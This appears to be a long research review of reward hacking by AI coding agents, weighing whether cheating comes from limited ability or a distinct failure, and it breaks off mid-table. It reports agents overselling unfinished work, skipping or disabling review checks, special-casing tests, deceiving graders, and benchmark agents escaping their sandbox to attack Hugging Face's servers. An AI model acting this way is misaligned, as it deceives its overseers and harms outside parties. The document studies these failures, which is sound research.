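Even a completely fixed reflex would support the distinct-failure explanation more than the missing-intelligence one. The agent would lack flexibility rather than knowledge, so teaching it more about dates or what users want would not remove the reflex.

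Reflexes and reward-seeking need different remedies, however. A reward-seeking agent may stop hacking if it expects a code review, but developers would have to retrain an agent that hacks by reflex on tasks where the habit loses reward.

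## Cheating observed in real use

Observing agents in ordinary use can show that they cheat on work people actually want done, and roughly how often. It is much weaker evidence of why they cheat, unless the agent leaves a record of what it knew. The observer sees one agent do one piece of work, usually without knowing whether the agent could have done it properly. Unlike in an experiment, nobody has planted an exploit, made the tests impossible to pass or kept a second copy of the agent for comparison.

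### Greenblatt's experience with difficult work

Ryan Greenblatt's essay on "apparent-success-seeking", which Redwood Research published in April 2026, draws mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. On very hard tasks that ran for a long time without supervision, they commonly cheated and did not make this clear in their reports. On some kinds of task, Greenblatt saw cheating well over half the time.

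The problems were worst on large or difficult jobs whose results were hard to check automatically. Greenblatt acknowledges that using the models this way is unusual, and expects far fewer problems when someone works closely with one on typical programming. Fixing a leap-year bug is closer to typical programming.

Greenblatt doubts that models that try to look successful in this way are pursuing one coherent goal. Greenblatt thinks they more likely act on a jumble of motives and habits that were each rewarded in training, with motivated reasoning contributing. If graders cannot easily check a piece of work, training may reward a model for leaving out the parts most likely to go visibly wrong and not mentioning it. Greenblatt does not think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything, and has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct, obviously intentional lie. Greenblatt's account is a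 version of the distinct-failure explanation in which learned reflexes cause much of the behavior.

But Greenblatt also concedes that for many of the examples, it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. In one example, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, and to work thoroughly and on its own. It often skipped substantial parts of the project and did not mention this in its final report. Yet when Greenblatt asks a model that has done this whether it completed the full instructions, it typically answers immediately that it did not.

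The model answered immediately, without further work to discover the gap, which suggests that it already knew and could have mentioned the gap in its report. It also tended to skip the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail. If it had simply forgotten some of its instructions, it would presumably have skipped easy parts too.

On the other reading, the model had lost track of the assignment and compared its work with the instructions only when asked. Opus 4.5 often stopped shortly before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, left tasks badly unfinished much less often, and Greenblatt attributes the improvement mostly to the larger window. Limited ability would also explain why the model didn't complete the harder parts. As with o3's admissions to METR, a correct answer afterwards does not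 show what the model had in mind when it wrote its report.

Greenblatt's attempts to fix the problem provide some evidence against forgetting as the explanation. One of them kept the agent working until it wrote a sentence saying it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, the model sometimes blamed time constraints that did not exist, which forgetting does not easily explain. Asked about these excuses, the model said it had been looking for a reason to stop, but Greenblatt gives this little weight because another model could have reached the same diagnosis by reading the transcript.

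However, the reviewing agents often missed cheating unless Greenblatt told them what kind to look for, even though they had not done the work and had no failure of their own to hide. Greenblatt thinks they were surprisingly gullible and that the other agents' reports misled them. If poor judgement can make a model overlook another agent's cheating, it may also explain some of the cases where a model fails to report its own.

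### Real coding sessions

One person's experience cannot show how common these problems are. The AI research organisation Transluce looked for two of them in about 8,600 real coding sessions and published the results in August 2026 as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. In "overselling", the agent leaves the user believing that the work is more complete or better tested than the session record supports. In "monitor evasion", the agent weakens or skips a test, review or other check without the user's permission. Transluce took the idea for these categories from Greenblatt's essay, so the study tests Greenblatt's impressions on other people's work but did not discover the pattern independently.

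The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against detailed written criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict. A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example if unreviewed code went straight into a live product.

| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
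|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The SWE-chat percentages amount to about 95 sessions with severe monitor evasion and 86 with severe overselling. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from a single user, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that agents could break. Many sessions have no such rules or checks, so the chance that an agent will evade a check when it meets one must be higher than 1.9 percent. The difference between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions also suggests that the rates depend heavily on who is using the agents and for what.

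The criteria do not count honest mistakes as flagrant conduct. An agent that misreads a log and wrongly reports success may have oversold its work, but the judge should not rate this as severe on the grounds of flagrant conduct. The severe cases should therefore favour the distinct-failure explanation, though some do so less clearly than the criteria suggest.

In one session, the agent had to ask the user questions about a planned feature, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had chosen a particular option. It then saved these decisions in a file for other agents to follow. This counts as flagrant under the criteria, because a blank answer contains nothing for an agent to misread. But the agent also stated the invented choices in its private reasoning, where it had no obvious motive to mislead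 the user, so it may have believed them. Language models sometimes fill gaps with plausible inventions, which looks more like a failure of ability than a wish to deceive.

Other cases are harder to attribute to incompetence. One agent had written changes that needed a reviewer's approval before being merged into a project's main version. It told the user that it was merging them, turned off the approval requirement, merged the changes and turned the requirement back on. Another agent faced a long list of errors in some test files. It noted that it could either fix them all or add a line to make the checker skip those files, and it added the line because that was quicker. This closely resembles special-casing the date function, except that here the agent wrote down the proper fix before rejecting it.

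A third agent recognised that the user had explicitly asked for a particular review process and that it should respect the request. It then decided that the fix was too small to need the process and skipped it. The agent had understood the instruction, so misunderstanding does not explain the violation. Transluce often found this kind of reasoning in the severe cases of monitor evasion, with agents calling a shortcut "pragmatic" or "expedient".

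Even in real sessions, it is not always clear what the user wanted. One user kept giving work to an agent that repeatedly overrode the project's protections, and may have been glad to avoid the usual process. Agents also often said they could ignore failing tests because the failures were unrelated to their changes. They seldom checked, so Transluce could not tell whether most of these claims were true. Transluce did not try to measure laziness, because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent could have done more.

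### User reports

Public complaints about agents cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from GitHub, Hacker News and the discussion site LessWrong. A language model sorted them into categories that can overlap. Only 217 reports, or 6.0 percent, have the label "reward hacking". Another 87 have the label "metric spoofing" and 45 "test tampering". Together, the three labels cover at most 349 reports, or 9.7 percent.

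The two largest categories are "overeagerness", at 43.4 percent, and "other misalignment", at 43.1 percent. Anthropic uses "overeagerness" for agents that take unauthorised steps to finish a task, such as using credentials they shouldn't. Some of these agents may have been trying to score well and others trying too hard to help, and a label based on a short complaint cannot reliably distinguish the two motives.

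These figures describe complaints. The collection has no record of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can use it to calculate how often agents cheat. It also overrepresents misbehaviour that users notice. A user will quickly notice deleted files but may not notice a special-cased date function until the next leap year. Reward hacking is therefore probably more common, relative to other faults, than 6 percent suggests. On the other hand, people who post on LessWrong are more likely than most to know the term and look for examples.

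The collection describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events". Even an accurate report usually contains little evidence of why the agent cheated. A user who finds a disabled test can see what the agent did, but not whether it could have fixed the code or what it thought the user wanted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident with the best evidence about motives happened during an internal OpenAI test that was not designed to tempt agents into cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden flag as proof, much as in AISI's tests. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some escaped these restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts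 AI models and datasets.

OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR also investigated the incident, together with Greenblatt. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

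Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

This is strong evidence that being stuck contributed to the cheating, as it did in several of the tests with impossible tasks. But being stuck was not enough to make an agent cheat. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. If OpenAI spread the agents evenly over the tasks, several thousand had a task that no model had solved, and most of those agents never used the board. Some may have run out of time before they found the board. OpenAI reports that agents were more likely to take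 part when it allowed them to reason for longer.

Greater ability would not have helped with a truly impossible task, and some agents realised that their task was impossible. The agent that started the board had already concluded that the flaw in its program could not reveal the flag, but it asked other agents for ideas instead of reporting this and stopping. The missing-intelligence explanation can account for an agent that keeps trying because it doesn't realise that a task is hopeless, but this agent did realise it.

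### What the agents were trying to achieve

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the write-up of the user-report collection, says the agents broke in to reach the ExploitGym solutions, but the transcripts show a less obvious motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not just submit these flags, because some of them had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. Many joined the attack to learn how this check worked and how to fool it.

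Wijk and colleagues used a language model to identify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to learn about the grader in about 60 of the 100 cases, and to find solutions or earlier attempts in about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

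The check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the benchmark. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the days they spent on the attack did not improve their scores. Their false belief about the grader therefore strongly affected what they did. An agent with only a fixed habit of looking up answers would have had no reason to continue once it had the flag. The incident resembles an unplanned version of the experiments on beliefs about graders, but without a comparison group of agents with a different belief.

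The agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions fit the same explanation. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small tests in which an agent made one command look like another. Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain this kind of tampering, its stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people.

Misunderstanding explains very little of this. Under the instructions, an agent had to use the specified flaw and would fail if it used any other method. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described their actions as unintended, and they found no agent that had decided the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Others refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the attack "clearly unethical".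 But refusals were rare, and of 533 agents already using the board before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

Some of the behaviour does not look like the pursuit of a high score. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. Many of the agents that ran these experiments had little to lose, because they believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing a flag they had not earned. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents in some settings, and believes the unauthorised communication came from this training.

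### Skill and poor judgement

The cheating took far more skill than adding three hard-coded answers to a date function. The agents found previously unknown security flaws, combined them, and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also built shared tools, divided up the work, and kept their instructions from conflicting. Wijk and colleagues think that some of what the group achieved was beyond any single agent of similar ability. Agents that can do this do not lack intelligence in any general sense.

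But their judgement was often poor. They spent days trying to defeat a check that wasn't there, and many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it. The first agent seems to have misjudged whom to trust, and better judgement might have prevented that mistake even in an agent that wanted a high score.

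The investigators' methods are a reason for some caution about their findings. They spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it read about, which could have made those agents seem better intentioned or better coordinated than they were. The quotations from the agents' reasoning are therefore more reliable than the counts of how many agents had each motive.

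### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI also searched the research model's training for similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and received a reward. Such cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the model, and so did attempts to probe systems the agent was not supposed to touch. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible because they depended on files the agent could not access.

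We would expect this if outcome-based reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat when stuck. But it is only a correlation, because OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the rewarded cheats.

OpenAI built a new test of how readily a trained model attacks computer systems while working on ExploitGym. It found that the attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Such a large drop is unlikely to mean the model had become less skilled at hacking. The instructions may have made the limits clearer, the software may have left fewer opportunities, or the model may have behaved differently because the setting looked less like an exam. Testing the instructions and software separately would help show which of these mattered.

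## Whether more capable models cheat less

If reward hacking comes from missing intelligence, more capable models should cheat less. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly skilled, but one incident cannot show whether skill makes cheating more or less common.

Results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat less. Rogero found that they generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* and in an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, but less in the SpecBench benchmark. METR recorded its highest rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model. The results differ partly because the studies count different things as cheating.

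### SpecBench

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and a set of visible tests that check features one at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination, which the specification also requires. For a database, the visible tests join, group and filter records separately, while a hidden test may do all three in one query. The measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two scores:

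gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps between the two pass rates. But even strong models had large gaps. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Longer programs had larger gaps, with a maximum of 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

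The trend with capability fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence because it follows almost automatically from how the gap is defined. Suppose two models both pass 98 percent of the visible tests, but one passes 80 percent of the hidden tests and the other passes 50 percent. The gaps between their visible and hidden scores are 18 and 48 points. When visible scores are all about the same, the gap mostly measures how much of the program doesn't work, so a model that programs better will have a smaller gap even if it is just as willing to cheat.

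Most of the gaps came from incomplete work. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a query combined them. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, and found that deliberate exploits were rare.

In one exploit, Codex wrote a "compiler" that was just a 2,900-line table of answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept the table instead because it compared only scores on the visible tests.

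In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agents could do most of the missing work once a visible test required it. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, probably because the agents found the work too hard. SpecBench's overall trend therefore combines failures to do work the agents were capable of with failures on work that was probably too hard for them.

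More ability may not help when the tests leave out a requirement. Another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision, passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as programs that pass a function too many arguments. The test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs.

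### Safety games in text form

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games from 2017, into text. The games record an observed reward, the score the agent is supposed to maximise, and a hidden reward, which measures whether it did what the designers wanted. The two differ by design. In a miniature boat race, an agent can collect observed reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile without completing a lap, much like the boat in CoastRunners.

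GPT-5-mini fell into this loop and got a hidden reward of 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got 48.4, close to the maximum. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got −9.1, or 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. This fits the missing-intelligence explanation, because the Thinking model inferred a goal that the Instruct model could not fully achieve even with explicit instructions.

Other games gave different results. In one, the agent should water tomato plants but can tamper with its own view so that they all look watered. The Thinking model's observed reward exceeded its hidden reward by 4 points, while the Instruct model's two rewards were equal. In another game, a forbidden shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested took the shortcut with or without a supervisor, and their observed rewards exceeded their hidden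 rewards by 13.5 to 17.1 points.

These tests are weak evidence about disposition, because the prompts explained neither the goal nor the scoring. A model that doesn't know what earns points cannot be choosing points over the goal. Good results can be misleading too. The Thinking model did very well in a game that tests whether a model accepts being interrupted, but only because it mistook the off-switch for an item to collect.

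Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise observed reward. Before training, all four scored very badly on both measures. Afterwards, all four went back and forth over one tile in the boat race. The two largest got an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0.

In the shortcut game, the model with 7 billion parameters scored about 25 on the observed measure and 10 on the hidden one in two of its three training runs. The largest model scored about 40 and 25, although its training stopped early because of the cost. It did better on both measures, but the gap between observed and hidden scores was about 15 points for both models.

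Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. The models can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they find the exploit almost immediately and rarely try anything else. This kind of cheating requires some ability, and the larger models' extra ability did not lead them to explore more. But even the largest of them is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

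### Gray Swan's tracker

The most recent comparison is in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

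| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between 4.1 and 50.9 percent is too large to be due to chance, but small differences in the table may be, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

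Greater ability could explain some of this. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the behaviour that Gray Swan counts could also result from poor judgement. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and did not report this. A more careful agent might have checked who was using the file.

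But developers may also have trained their newer models specifically not to cheat. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* discusses an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI said misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. The essay argues that OpenAI would have needed new techniques to correct such serious reward hacking so quickly, and that the largest improvements were in areas related to the Hugging Face incident, while misbehaviour in more realistic tests stayed about the same. If that is right, training aimed at particular situations explains the improvement better than a general gain in understanding does.

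The essay suggests that Astra may recognise tests and behave better in them. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model could still guess that an unfamiliar scenario is a test. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's tests is far below the 34 percent it reached in the November tests when the prompt did not mention that the environment measured its behaviour. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so the gap does not prove that Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's tests, but it does show that a low rate in one set is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

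A low cheating rate can also rise when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents from six frontier models rarely cheated alone, but 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat get accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The example may have taught them an exploit they would not have found, but it did not make them less able to do the task honestly.

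### Consistent and random errors

A cheating rate doesn't show whether cheating is a systematic failure or something closer to an accident. One way to examine this is to divide errors into bias and variance, as *The Hot Mess of AI* does. Suppose a model writes the date function four times, and each version counts the days in a 30-day period.

| Four answers | Average answer | Consistent part | Random part | Total error |
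|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29, 29, 29, 29 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 29, 31, 29, 31 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 29, 29, 29, 31 | 29.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The total error is the average squared distance from the right answer. The consistent part, or squared bias, is the squared distance between the average answer and the right one. The random part, or variance, is the average squared distance between the answers and their own average. In the first row, the model misses the leap day every time. In the second row, it is wrong as often and by as much, but in no particular direction.

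The researchers applied the same idea to exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of its error was. Among Qwen3 models tested on MMLU, larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the random share of their error was smaller than for small models. On the hardest questions it tended to be larger, but that trend was noisy.

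They conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent rather than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. But their coding measure scores a solution by which tests it passes, so it records no error for a special-cased function that passes every test. This weakens what would otherwise seem to be evidence against treating cheating as systematic.

They also believe their tasks had no meaningful reward misspecification, meaning the training objective matched what the designers wanted. Where the two differ, they expect the resulting bias to dominate, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one. If a grader rewards special-casing, a more capable model may learn to special-case more reliably. They therefore see their results as a reason to do more research on reward hacking.

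The same calculation can be applied to cheating itself, with each run scored 1 if the agent cheats and 0, the right answer, if it does not. If an agent cheats on a task with probability p, its total error is p, of which p² is consistent and p(1 − p) is random.

Two agents could each attempt ten tasks many times and cheat in 10 percent of runs overall, but in different patterns. If one always cheats on a single task and never on the others, all its error is consistent. If the other has a 10 percent chance of cheating on each task, 90 percent of its error is random, meaning only that the same task does not always lead to cheating. The first agent is probably responding to something about that one task, which may be impossible. The second agent's cheating may still be deliberate every time.

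An average such as Gray Swan's 4.1 percent cannot distinguish these two agents. Separate results for each scenario could show the difference, though five runs per variant would give only a rough estimate.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Differences in training make it hard to tell whether capability explains a difference in cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated far more than DeepSeek-V3, although both were built from the same pretrained model. Models from different companies differ in both training and capability, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of capability.

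Models may also respond differently to different exploits. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, three models tried to speed up code for graphics processors. A run counted as reward hacking if the code became faster in isolation but did not speed up the larger program that used it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at 84.0 percent, and GPT-5.1-Codex the lowest, at 70.5 percent. On ten algorithm problems, GPT-5.1-Codex had a higher rate than Claude Opus 4.5, at 55.7 percent compared with 33.3 percent. The second set of rates is imprecise, and an honest optimisation could be counted as reward hacking in either set, but the results do not support a single ranking of models by their tendency to cheat.

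The difficulty of a task depends on the agent attempting it. The invented numbers below describe two last-resort agents. They are equally willing to take an exploit (t), but the larger one is better at honest work (s) and at finding exploits (f).

| Model and tasks | s | f | t | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, shared tasks | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Larger model, shared tasks | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% |
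| Larger model, harder tasks that it solves half the time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22.5% |

The larger model cheats less on the shared tasks because it gets stuck less often, but it cheats more on tasks that are as hard for it as the shared tasks are for the smaller model. Two research teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two models, even though the models are equally willing to cheat.

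More capable models may also cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Suppose one model cheats crudely in 10 percent of runs and a judge catches 90 percent of these cheats, while another cheats subtly in 20 percent of runs and the judge catches 40 percent. The recorded cheating rates would be 9 and 8 percent, so the model that cheats twice as often would look slightly better. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* raises this worry about Astra, calling a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination".

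Hidden tests do not remove the problem. Gabor and colleagues found that they flag honest mistakes and miss some cheats. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers human inspection and language-model judges potentially unreliable. The benchmark instead adds exploits to real command-line tasks, and a program can detect when a model uses them. The count is more reliable for those exploits, but a model may still find others that nobody planted.

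### A more informative comparison

A better experiment would use models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way. For each model, researchers would choose tasks it solves about half the time when no exploit is available, then add exploits whose use a program can detect. They would also ask each model to look for the exploits, as EleutherAI did, to see whether larger models find more of them. Running all the models on a shared set of tasks too would show how much of any difference in cheating comes from larger models getting stuck less often.

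If the larger models cheated less even on tasks matched to their ability, and could find the exploits just as easily, a plausible reason would be that they better understand what users want. If they cheated less only on the shared tasks, the improvement would probably last only until people gave them harder work.

Some existing experiments do part of this. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of one model family with the same settings, but gave every size the same games. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models learned to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm, their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. The cheating spread further in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which is the opposite of what the missing-intelligence explanation predicts. However, the measure was successful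 cheats, and GPT-4.1 may have been better at working out when a cheat would succeed.

Models given the same training may still differ in how willing they are to cheat. If the graders used in training have flaws, a larger model may find more of them, receive more reward for cheating and become more willing to cheat. Researchers could check this by training a second copy of each model with graders it cannot exploit. If the larger models cheated more than the smaller ones only after training with the flawed graders, their greater ability would have increased cheating by earning them more reward for it during training.

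## What cheating shows about reasoning ability

To compare how willing models are to cheat, researchers need to know how well each one does the task honestly, but cheating distorts the scores they would normally use to measure this. People also draw opposite conclusions from the same shortcut, none of which follows from the shortcut alone. Someone who sees only that the date function passes its tests may decide the agent can program, while someone who reads the code may decide it can't reason about dates. A clever shortcut may even look like a sign of high intelligence.

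### Scores that include cheating

In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor checked how much of one model's benchmark score came from looking up answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, tried to fix real bugs from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Another AI model read each problem and everything the agent did, without knowing whether the fix had passed. It judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

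The bugs came from public projects whose programmers had already fixed them. In 57 percent of all runs, the agent found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it searched the project's version history for the later change that fixed the bug.

Jain then removed the history, limited internet access to downloading software packages, and ran the benchmark again.

| Model | Original score | Score with restrictions |
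|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The original scores therefore overstated what the models could do alone. But Opus 4.8 could evidently have fixed many of the bugs it looked up. It passed 87.1 percent of the tasks and looked up the fix in 63 percent of those, so it looked up fixes for about 55 percent of all tasks and worked out fixes for about 32 percent. If it had looked up only the fixes it could not work out, its score should have fallen to about 32 percent. It fell only to 73.0 percent, which suggests that the model could have fixed roughly three quarters of the looked-up bugs itself.

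This estimate is rough because the model may have remembered some fixes from its training data, and the restrictions also blocked legitimate help such as online documentation. Looking up a fix is not always cheating. A programmer who found an existing fix for a bug would normally use it, and the user would be glad. It is a problem here because the benchmark is supposed to predict how well an agent fixes new bugs, whose fixes are not online.

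Cursor sells its own coding models, and the article favours benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which the company would not have wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models reward hack far more, although OpenAI's models did not show the same increase.

SWE-Bench Pro also has broken tasks, about 30 percent of the total according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If so, a model that passes 87.1 percent of the tasks must get at least 17 points of its score from broken ones.

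A sudden improvement on only one benchmark is a warning sign of cheating. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside. Its SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. The team found that the model was exploiting project history left in the test environment.

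### The US government's audit

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own past evaluations for similar problems. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, distinguishes "solution contamination", where a model gets access to the answer (such as by copying an online fix), from "grader gaming", where it exploits a flaw in the scoring (such as by special-casing the date function).

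CAISI found much less successful cheating than Cursor did. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1 percent of the records showed successful cheating through solution contamination and 0.2 percent through grader gaming. On an internal set of hacking tasks, the figure for grader gaming was 4.8 percent. The records came from older models. These figures are lower bounds, because people confirmed each success that CAISI counted, but the AI tool that searched the records may have missed others.

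Failed attempts to cheat were more common. In one set of hacking challenges, CAISI found that every model tried to guess the hidden flag on at least one task, and none guessed correctly. These attempts did not raise any scores, but they are evidence of what a model will try.

CAISI counts an unintended solution as cheating even if the model did not know that anyone would object. According to CAISI's *Background*, violating the evaluator's intent is what matters for a measurement. An innocent misunderstanding can therefore make a score just as misleading as deliberate cheating. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair to models that keep to the intended task.

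### METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon because the model cheated so often. This measure of ability is the time a person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

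The estimates in METR (2026) depend almost entirely on how one counts the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of handling cheats rests on an assumption about what the model would have done without the exploit. Counting cheats as failures, which is METR's normal practice, assumes the model would have failed, and Cursor's results suggest that this is often wrong. Counting them as successes assumes it would always have succeeded. Leaving them out assumes it would have done about as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

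METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

A model that takes a shortcut may still be able to reason. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that required working out a general rule from examples. In a simple case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead answered that train0 goes east.

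That answer labels both trains correctly, so a grader that checks only the labels will accept it. To catch such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars but kept everything else the same.

| Answer | Original trains | After renaming train0 to t1 and train1 to t2 |
|---|---|---|
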